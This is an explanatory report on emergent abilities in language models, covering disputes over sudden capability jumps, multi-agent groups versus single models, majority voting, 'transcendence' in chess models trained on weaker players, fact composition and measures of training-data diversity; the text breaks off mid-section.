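# Emergent capabilities from data diversity and multi-agent interaction in language models

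## What counts as an ability that no single model has?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a text continues. After training on very large collections of text, it can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, although nobody programmed these skills into it one by one. Researchers often call these abilities emergent. Some also claim that a model trained on sufficiently varied data can gain abilities found in none of its sources, or that several models working together can do what none of them could do alone.

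Both claims compare a whole with its parts. Much of the disagreement about them comes from researchers making different comparisons but describing the results in the same words.

### Models, agents and groups of agents

A language model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The parameters start out random. During training, an algorithm runs through the text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. Programmers specify only this learning procedure, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Trained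 models learn that apples grow on trees without anyone typing in that fact. The usual measure of progress is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It falls as predictions improve.

Developers usually train the model further after this first stage, called pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a verifier scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The verifier can be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum.

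A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and software turns these into text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the software uses those figures unchanged at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and near zero the software almost always picks the most likely token. Because of sampling, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Whether a model "can" solve a problem is therefore usually a matter of degree, since it may succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

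An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads inputs, produces messages or actions, and reads the results. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into five parts: a role, perception of its inputs, planning, memory, and the execution of actions, often with outside tools. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents, at least one of which reads what another has written. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two early systems for writing software, use written instructions to make one agent a product manager and another a programmer. In other systems, agents argue for opposing answers and a judge agent picks between them. The agents may be different models or copies of one model. Three copies that answer separately while a program counts their answers are not a multi-agent system in this sense, because none of them reads the others' answers. They are still an important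 comparison, because they are the alternative to a multi-agent system that takes the least compute.

### Two meanings of emergence

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. An ant colony is the standard example. In research on language models, the word acquired a narrower meaning when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied it to abilities that large models have but small models lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. As model size increases, test scores stay near random guessing and then rise steeply. Three-digit addition became the textbook case. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the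 sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump can come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and a test gives credit only when all *L* digits are right, the score is about *p* to the power *L*. This treats the digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation. For a five-digit answer, a model with *p* = 0.5 scores 3 per cent, one with *p* = 0.8 scores 33 per cent and one with *p* = 0.95 scores 77 per cent. Meanwhile, the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, so the models improve steadily but the all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look abrupt.

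Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they kept the models' answers fixed but counted wrong tokens instead of wrong sums, the jump disappeared. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match with the target text and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching might disguise gradual gains, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened that argument somewhat by showing that multiple-choice scoring has the same defect. Google's LaMDA models stopped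 showing jumps when the score reflected the probability they assigned to the right option.

However, the objection has not held up as a general explanation. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but misses by 7,000. They also report that Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, graded them by the probability they gave to the correct option, and still found the jumps. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by training progress instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) gives their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

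Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers normally train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data among models of the same size, and tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the procedure and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but a curve drawn through one model per size could jump from the failing cluster to the successful one. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. In a version of the experiment that used an existing language model, the jump was less impressive, because much of the difference between the clusters was whether the model had learned to answer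 in multiple-choice format at all.

However, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang examined several thousand models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The dispute has narrowed but remains unresolved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the rest reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

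Little of this bears on whether a group can do what its members cannot, because a curve that compares small models with large ones does not compare a whole with its parts. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a related criticism from complexity science in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They define emergence as a relation between parts and whole, which need not involve sudden change. Water, for example, has currents and pressure that no single molecule has, however gradually one adds the molecules. They also set a high standard for showing emergence. One must find a simpler description of the whole that predicts its behaviour without tracking the parts, and a good test score alone does not provide one. Researchers who claim emergence in groups of models rarely try to meet this standard, but they do use the part-to-whole meaning, which is the one that applies to groups and to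 mixtures of training data. In this sense, how suddenly an ability appears does not determine whether it belongs only to the whole.

### The claim and four ways to test it

The strong version of the claim is now common in textbooks and surveys. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, states that collectives of agents can have capabilities that no individual agent has, and Wang and colleagues define collective emergence similarly. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), however, presents this as a longer-term promise, in which the capabilities of the whole system will "exceed what any constituent agent could achieve alone".

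The word "alone" doesn't specify which agent is meant, how many attempts that agent gets or how much computation it may use. Depending on the answers, the claim can be nearly trivial or very hard to satisfy.

The most lenient comparison is between a group of models and its average member. Passing it shows only that the group does better than a member picked at random would on average. Suppose three models answer questions with two options. One is right 80 per cent of the time and the other two are right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, so their average is 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 65 per cent of the time. The group beats its average member, but a user would do far better to ask only the strongest model.

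Comparing the group with its best member removes that loophole, because a group passes only if it is more accurate than any of its members answering once. Researchers have to identify the best member on separate questions, since the top scorer on the test itself may just have been lucky. The same comparison defines transcendence, in which a model outscores the best of the human authors or other data sources it learned to imitate. However, many groups of agents consist of copies of one model, so their best and average members are practically the same, and such a group can pass simply because it does more work. For example, four agents that debate for three rounds write twelve answers, compared with one from a single agent.

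An equal-compute comparison addresses this by giving the single model the same resources as the group. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of independent answers by dividing the tokens a group writes by the average number one independent agent writes. If a group of four writes 12,000 tokens on a question and a lone agent typically writes 1,000, the group has to beat a majority vote over twelve independent answers. If it does, its organisation has improved the result beyond what separate attempts with the same number of tokens would achieve. The result depends on which resource is counted. Counting only written tokens favours groups that exchange long messages, because it ignores the compute agents use to read them. The result also depends on giving the single model a sensible way to use its tokens. He and colleagues argue that voting accounts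 for much of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to teamwork.

The strictest of the four is based on what any member could reach in many attempts. This is measured by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves problem *x* with probability *p*ₓ at each attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*ₓ)ᵏ, and pass@*k* is one minus the average of that quantity over all problems. He et al. prove that no method of choosing among *k* independent answers, whether a vote, a learned judge or a perfect judge, can exceed pass@*k*, because if none of the answers is correct, there is nothing correct to choose. A group that scores higher with the same number of attempts must have produced right answers that the separate attempts did not contain.

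A group of models that fails this test can still be useful. A single model achieves its pass@*k* score in practice only if something can recognise the right answer among its *k* attempts. This is easy when a program can check a proof or run a piece of code, so pass@*k* is then a realistic baseline for the group. When no such check exists, a group that chooses well among answers is useful even if it never finds one that the single model's attempts lack.

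When a group beats a single model's pass@*k*, the result holds only for that *k*. A model with one chance in a thousand of solving a problem will probably fail in ten attempts and probably succeed in ten thousand, so a group that beats pass@10 may only have made a rare success common. A group can also pass because its members hold different information. If four agents each hold one clue to a puzzle that needs all four, an agent working alone will rarely solve it however often it tries, but the group can solve it easily by pooling clues. He and colleagues use tasks of this kind and give each independent agent only one member's clues. The group's success then shows that exchanging messages mattered, but not that the group gained a skill its members lacked, since any one of them might have solved the puzzle with all four clues. Showing a new skill requires comparing the group with a single agent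 that has all the clues.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) approaches the problem through information instead of scores, and argues that distinguishing a genuine collective from a mere collection of agents requires a measure of synergy. Synergy is information about an outcome that several agents hold jointly and none holds alone. For example, suppose two agents each see one coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Predicting the outcome better than chance requires information from both agents. Synergy describes how the agents in a group relate to one another, and a group can have it and still score badly.

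### What a majority vote adds

Majority voting can raise accuracy without adding a new ability. If three voters answer questions with two options, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, where the 3 is there because any one of the voters could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is 64.8 per cent. The same calculation gives 68.3 per cent for five voters, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as more are added, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is usually wrong. If three voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

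Majority voting among three equally accurate voters raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 per cent, a useful gain for anyone who needs correct answers. If the voters are copies of one model, the advantage disappears when compute is equal, because one copy that answers three times and takes its most common answer also gets 64.8 per cent. The vote also falls far below pass@3, the chance that at least one of three answers is right, which is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 per cent. Whenever the majority is right, at least two voters have already given the right answer, so voting can suppress errors that the voters do not share but cannot supply an answer that all of them missed.

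The 93.6 per cent needs careful interpretation, because three random guesses would include the right answer on 87.5 per cent of the same two-option questions. On tests with few options, pass@*k* starts to measure guessing even at small *k*. It is a much better measure of ability when the answer is a number, a program or a proof that a model is unlikely to guess.

The assumption most likely to fail in this calculation is that the voters are independent. Suppose the voters still average 60 per cent, but half the questions are easy, and each voter gets 90 per cent of them right, while half are hard, and each voter gets 30 per cent right. The table gives the results for both cases, in per cent.

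| Number of voters | Uniform questions: majority right | Uniform questions: at least one right | Mixed questions: majority right | Mixed questions: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 93.6 | 59.4 | 82.8 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 99.0 | 57.7 | 91.6 |

On the mixed questions, the majority vote becomes less accurate as voters are added. With five voters, accuracy rises slightly on the easy half, to nearly 100 per cent, but falls from 30 to 16 per cent on the hard half. At least one of the five still gives the right answer on nine questions in ten, but on many of these the majority chooses a wrong one. Language models are closer to this case than to the textbook one, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues note that a vote among such copies soon stops improving as more are added.

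## Can a model outperform everyone whose data it was trained on?

The people who wrote a model's training data differ from one another more than copies of one model do, and a model that learns from all of them may combine their answers in something close to a majority vote. It could then outperform every one of them, even if it was trained only to imitate them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect, worked out conditions under which it occurs and produced it in a chess-playing model.

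### How imitation turns into a vote

Zhang and colleagues call every source of training data an expert, however weak. Given an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* produces output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A reward function scores each output, and *R*(*f*ᵢ) is the expert's average reward over the test inputs. A model *f̂* trained on *k* experts achieves transcendence if

*R*(*f̂*) > max(*R*(*f*₁), …, *R*(*f*ₖ)).

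The model only has to beat a single answer from the best expert, not a vote among the experts or the best of many attempts.

The proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and experts who are all equally likely to have supplied the output for any given input. Under these assumptions, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the average of the experts:

*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

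At temperature 1, the model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 never achieves transcendence.

Lowering the temperature changes this. Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each finds it 45 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a blunder the other player never makes. At temperature 1, a model that imitates the average of the two plays the good move 45 per cent of the time and each blunder 27.5 per cent, so it does no better than either player. At temperature 0.5 it plays the good move 57 per cent of the time and at 0.1 about 99 per cent, and the rate approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. This happens because the good move is the only one the players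 share, which makes it the most likely move in the average even though each player usually blunders.

Near temperature zero, the model gives the most common answer among its experts, even if that answer makes up less than half of the total. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model achieves transcendence at every temperature below some threshold if and only if this answer earns more on average than the best expert. This leaves open when the most common answer is a good one.

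"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" proves that a model sampled at low temperature can outperform every expert it was trained on in two simple cases. In one, several experts each know a different part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere. Their guesses scatter over many wrong answers, while the expert who knows the subject adds weight to the right one. In the other, a single expert knows every answer but picks at random some fraction of the time. The right answer is still the most common, so a model trained on this expert would be perfect at low temperature. Outperforming the experts therefore doesn't strictly require many people, but it does require their errors to be scattered over different wrong answers.

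This vote, like any other, cannot produce an answer that none of the experts gives. But the model can take a series of good steps more reliably than they do. A player who avoids a blunder on 95 per cent of moves will get through a 38-move game without one only about 14 per cent of the time. A model that filtered out those blunders could play a better game than any of its sources while using only moves that they sometimes play.

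### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The full collection held about a billion games played between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. Each game was written as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

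Each model then played 300 games against three strength levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The researchers had first measured each level's rating on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper puts the first model closer to 1450. Even a 450-point gain is large, since a player with that advantage is expected to score about 93 per cent against the lower-rated player under the standard rating formula. The gain disappeared at temperature 1, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its data at any temperature.

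To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at the lowest temperature by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. They compared each move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature move raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. In most positions it made little difference, but in a few the gain exceeded 5 points. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked first 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent at temperature 1. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but sometimes make serious mistakes, which differ from player to player.

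Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model trained on players up to 1500 to a lack of diversity, by which they mean variety in the moves that players choose in the same position. They measure it by normalised entropy. If players choose move *y* with frequency *p*(*y*), the entropy is −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), and dividing by log₂ of the number of legal moves puts it between 0 and 1. With 16 legal moves, the measure is 0 if everyone plays the same one, 0.5 if players split evenly between four, and 1 if they split evenly between all 16. The average over common positions was highest for the games of players up to 1000 and lowest for those of players up to 1500.

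That is fairly weak evidence that diversity caused the difference. The researchers could compute the measure only for positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and most positions after move 16 occur just once, so the measure leaves out most of the middle game. It also counts variety of any kind. Players who split between two equally good openings raise the entropy, but their disagreement doesn't cancel errors. There are only three datasets, and they differ in the players' skill as well as in their variety. A small model that has to work out the position from a string of moves may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever data it is trained on.

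An earlier project supports that suspicion. In 2020 another group built Maia, a family of nine neural networks that predict human moves on Lichess, each trained on games between players of similar rating, from 1100 to 1900. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Maia plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a temperature of zero. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that all nine play above the level of their training games. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia 1100's rating in fast games as 1487. Maia receives the board position directly, and the versions trained on players rated around 1500 and 1900 still surpassed those players. A shortage of variety among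 stronger players is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the chess model of Zhang and colleagues failed at 1500, though the two projects measured ratings differently.

Some readers thought the name too grand. In a LessWrong discussion of *Transcendence* from June 2024, one commenter called it a "simple ensemble effect" and asked whether Francis Galton, who averaged a crowd's guesses of an animal's weight, should have said that the crowd had transcended. Another pointed out that simple statistical formulas, fitted to predict an expert's judgements, often beat the expert. Both are right that the effect is old, and Zhang and colleagues connect it to a long literature on combining models. Their contribution is to show that ordinary next-token training produces the effect without anyone collecting votes.

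They also tried the idea on text, with less success. Several language models of up to 7 billion parameters scored better at low temperature on SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages. But nobody knows how the people who wrote those models' training data would have scored, so the result shows only that low temperature helps.

Zhang and colleagues write that the chess result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. They say that low temperature leads to "just denoising of errors" and not to novel abstract reasoning.

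### When the sources share their mistakes

A vote can't help when most people are wrong in the same way, which is common on specialised subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish three ways a model might outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the model cancels its sources' errors, as in chess. In skill selection, it relies on whichever source knows the subject. In skill generalisation, which this report calls composition, it combines what different sources know to answer a question that none of them could.

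Selection works because people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have written about every input. Let *g*ᵢ be the share of the text about input *x* that comes from expert *i*. The model then learns an average of the experts weighted by *g*ᵢ, which varies with the input. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, the model answers legal questions mostly as a lawyer would and medical questions mostly as a doctor would. Because the weights vary, it can outperform both overall, even at temperature 1.

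Theorem 2.1 in their paper gives a condition for this with two experts. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the experts' expected rewards on an input, transcendence requires that

E[(*r*₁ − *r*₂)(*g*₁ − *g*₂)] > 0,

where E is the average over test inputs. Roughly, the better expert on an input should also be the one who writes more about it. The proof is short. The model's reward on an input is *g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂, which exceeds the first expert's by *g*₂(*r*₂ − *r*₁) and the second's by *g*₁(*r*₁ − *r*₂). Both must be positive on average if the model is to beat both experts, and adding them gives the condition.

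Suppose each expert knows half of a subject, is always wrong about the other half, and devotes 80 per cent of their writing to the half they know. A model that gives each answer as often as it appears in their combined text is right 80 per cent of the time, while each expert is right 50 per cent of the time.

However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose one expert is always right and writes 90 per cent of the text on everything, while the other is always wrong and writes the remaining 10 per cent. The expression is now 0.8, higher than before, but the model is right only 90 per cent of the time, so it does worse than the better expert. The theorem also applies only to sampling at temperature 1. When experts write equally about everything, the expression is zero, yet a model at low temperature can still beat them all if they tend to make different mistakes.

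An example with three experts shows how selection and low temperature interact. Each expert knows a different third of a subject, and on every question the two who don't know the answer share the same misconception. If all three write equally about everything, two thirds of the text on each question repeats the misconception, and a model that picks the most common answer gets every question wrong. If each expert writes 60 per cent of the text about their own third, the right answer is the most common one on every question, so the same model always gives it. The table adds two cases for comparison, with all scores in per cent. In its first row, experts guess among ten possible answers outside their own third instead of sharing a misconception.

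| Share of text written by the expert who knows | Errors of the others | Each expert alone | Model at temperature 1 | Model picking the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Random guesses | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| One third | Shared misconception | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 45% | Shared misconception | 33 | 45 | 0 |
| 60% | Shared misconception | 33 | 60 | 100 |

When the knowledgeable expert writes 45 per cent of the text, a model at temperature 1 outperforms all three experts, and lowering the temperature eliminates the gain. Low temperature amplifies the most common answer, so it helps only when that answer is right.

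Knowing who wrote each text could help even when experts write equally about everything. *REALM* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that estimates each annotator's expertise from only their identity and their answers. It treats each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess, and gives more weight to the prediction for annotators who seem more reliable. But errors that come from a shared misconception aren't random. In the three-expert example, two of the experts always agree, so a method that looks for random errors could conclude that the third is unreliable.

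### Tests with invented experts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three modes in an artificial world where they controlled what each expert knew. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an open database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have already learned the facts. The network had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these entities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs and then had it complete each fact.

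The denoising experiment used experts who were each right about the same share of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model got over 80 per cent right at temperature zero, but stayed close to 20 per cent at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is by far the most common. These conditions are ideal for a vote, and real data is less favourable because people copy from each other and fall for the same plausible mistakes.

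To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics, gave the experts different specialities, and varied how strongly they kept to them. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert was right about only 1 per cent of all facts. It did better the more the experts kept to their own topics. But even in the least selective setting reported, an expert who knew a topic fully was five times as likely to write down a fact from it as one who knew nothing about it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when ignorant people write nearly as much as knowledgeable ones. Judging by the description, the false beliefs also seem to have been generated separately for each expert. If so, some of the success came from errors cancelling out, and the experiment tests shared misconceptions less well than the three-expert example does.

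### Combining facts that no source combined

Composition comes closest to a new ability, because the model must answer questions that none of its sources could. Abreu and colleagues tested it with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert could name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died, but the training data of a model trained on both experts' writing contains both facts.

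For this harder task they used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. In addition to the single facts, they trained it on 80,000 two-hop facts so that it would learn what such questions look like. Each was a fact that a single expert could have worked out alone. The test used two-hop questions whose facts belonged to different experts.

The model answered 34 per cent of them correctly. Simply naming the entity of the right type that appears most often with the second relation gets about 20 per cent, without combining any facts. The model knew nearly all the single facts but lacked the ability to connect them. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37 per cent. Rephrasing the two-hop examples made no difference, but the score rose steadily as their number increased.

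Abreu and colleagues explain this by assuming that a model learns the simplest rule that fits its data. It can memorise every two-hop answer, which takes one entry per example. Or it can store the single facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of space for the method of combining them. Once the two-hop examples sufficiently outnumber the facts, combining is simpler, and it also works on new questions. But the model had 80,000 examples and only about 54,500 facts to store. Unless combining takes up a lot of space, the model should have switched to it and answered nearly everything. It scored 34 per cent, which suggests that real training follows this account only loosely.

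Letting the model write out its reasoning helped much more. When it wrote the name of the intermediate entity before the answer, the score rose to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns composition into selection. To write "Galadron Abyss", the model only has to complete a fact that one of its sources stated. That name then becomes part of the input, and to name the head of government, the model only has to complete a fact that another source stated, so neither step goes beyond what some expert knew. Without the written step, the model has to look up both facts before it writes anything. Writing the step also uses extra computation, since the model runs again for every token it produces.

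Other experiments suggest that even 34 per cent is hard to reach. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where people were born. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. When asked for the birthplace of someone's spouse, they did well if they could reason in writing, but no better than chance if they had to answer at once. The researchers suspected that a network might store the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, making it too late to look up the birthplace once the network had found the spouse, but forcing the facts into the right order did not help.

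The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document. In real data, however, one author would usually have known both facts, so the model would not be going beyond its sources. The models also often succeeded when they had learned one fact in pre-training and the other in fine-tuning, which supports the claim better. After fine-tuning on the fact that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

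The amount of practice may partly explain why Abreu and colleagues got a different result. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on two-hop questions about 450 sets of facts, with each question phrased 30 ways, while Abreu and colleagues used 80,000 different two-hop facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) also concludes that models can learn to combine facts without written steps, but only with a great deal of training data.

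Composition becomes harder still when the inputs look unlike anything in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess model on Stockfish's preferred moves and tested it on kinds of positions they had removed from its training data. When a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, the model still played legal moves 97 per cent of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, it played legal moves 90 per cent of the time but found Stockfish's preferred move only 2 per cent of the time. The rules transferred to unfamiliar positions much better than good play did. They also credit transcendence with combining experts' strengths into "novel, superior strategies", which is more than either transcendence paper demonstrates. Their own model learned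 from a single expert, Stockfish, so it doesn't test the claim.

The largest recent models are much better at combining facts without written steps. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death, and 34 per cent of three-hop questions. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, from September 2026, found another large improvement between two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The low scores in earlier experiments therefore do not reflect a fixed limit of language models. These tests show that models can combine what they have learned, but they use real facts, and plenty of people know both Tesla's age at death and the periodic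 table. Only the experiments with invented facts can establish that no single source already had the answer.

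## How much does varied training data matter in language models?

A model needed sources that made different mistakes in order to cancel those mistakes out. It needed many different two-hop examples, which require combining two facts, to learn to connect the sources' facts. Training a model to go beyond its examples therefore requires knowing which kind of variety helps and how to tell whether a dataset has it.

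### How to measure variety

The simplest measure of diversity in training data is a count of subjects, languages, websites or tasks. But a count ignores proportions, so a dataset that is 99 per cent news, with nine other subjects sharing the rest, gets the same score as one split evenly among the ten. Entropy, which Zhang and colleagues applied to chess moves, accounts for proportions and is 0.11 bits for the first dataset and 3.32 bits for the second. However, someone still has to choose the categories, and entropy ignores how similar they are, even though physics is closer to chemistry than to poetry.

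Other measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One such measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts, but it can be misleading. Suppose 100 questions lie on a line of length 1. If half are copies of one question at the left end and half are copies of another at the right end, the average distance is 0.51. If all 100 are different and evenly spaced, it is only 0.34, so the two repeated questions score as more varied than the hundred different ones. The average distance to the nearest neighbour avoids this mistake because it is zero for the copies. But it is also zero whenever every question appears exactly twice, however many different questions there are.

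*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposed a measure that combines similarity with proportions and can be read as the effective number of different items in a sample. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out, one fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair of *n* items, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n* add up to 1 and indicate how much of the table each independent pattern accounts for. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

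Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Ten identical items score 1, ten completely different items score 10, and two items with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. For nine copies of one item plus one completely different item, the standard score is 1.38, but a version that emphasises rare items gives 1.90 and the one most sensitive to duplicates gives 1.11. The choice of similarity measure matters more than the choice of score. With an embedding that mainly registers topics, a hundred percentage problems about bakers, pilots and dentists will score as varied, although one method solves them all.

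### Too many combinations to memorise

One argument for varied training data is that skills can be combined in far more ways than anyone could write examples for. A set of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a model able to handle even a tenth of such combinations must have learned some that were not in its training data.

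Counting triples from a list of 1,000 skills doesn't quite show that a model must combine skills in ways absent from its training data, because the data might include most of those triples. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) estimates that RedPajama, a large public collection of text, has at most 50 billion sentences. That is up to 300 sentences for every triple, and a passage that draws on ten skills contains 120 triples. The argument is much stronger for larger combinations or longer lists of skills. Arora and Goyal have tens of thousands of skills in mind, and 10,000 skills already form over 400 trillion sets of four.

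Counting shows that a model can't have memorised every combination, but doesn't explain how it could learn the ones missing from its training data. To explain this, Arora and Goyal imagine that each passage of text requires *k* randomly chosen skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the passage. They assume that the model's errors rise and fall with its excess loss, which is the loss that remains after subtracting the unpredictability of language itself. Under the scaling law they use, increasing both model size and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss.

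Suppose a model misunderstands 10 per cent of passages, each of which draws on *k* random skills. Because the skills are mixed at random, Arora and Goyal can prove a limit on how many of them have error rates far above 10 per cent. Suppose also that a tenfold increase in the model's size halves the share of passages it misunderstands, to 5 per cent. If the passages are then joined two at a time, at most 10 per cent of the joined passages contain an error, and each can be treated as *k* random pairs of skills. The same proof therefore gives the larger model the guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills, and another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four. The guarantee is also stronger when each passage draws on more skills, which is a reason to prefer text that mixes skills over text that shows them one at a time.

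The proof doesn't explain why models generalise, though. It assumes that loss falls on fresh text, which already includes combinations of skills missing from the training data, and works out what follows. Real text also doesn't mix skills at random; contract law, for example, rarely appears alongside nursery rhymes.

### Testing combinations of skills

Yu and colleagues built Skill-Mix to test the prediction. The program picks *k* skills at random from a list of 101 that includes metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q"). It then adds one of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or duelling. The model being tested must write at most *k* − 1 sentences on the topic that show all *k* skills. Another model grades the text on each skill, relevance, coherence and length. When the researchers took the test themselves, they needed over seven minutes on average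 for four skills.

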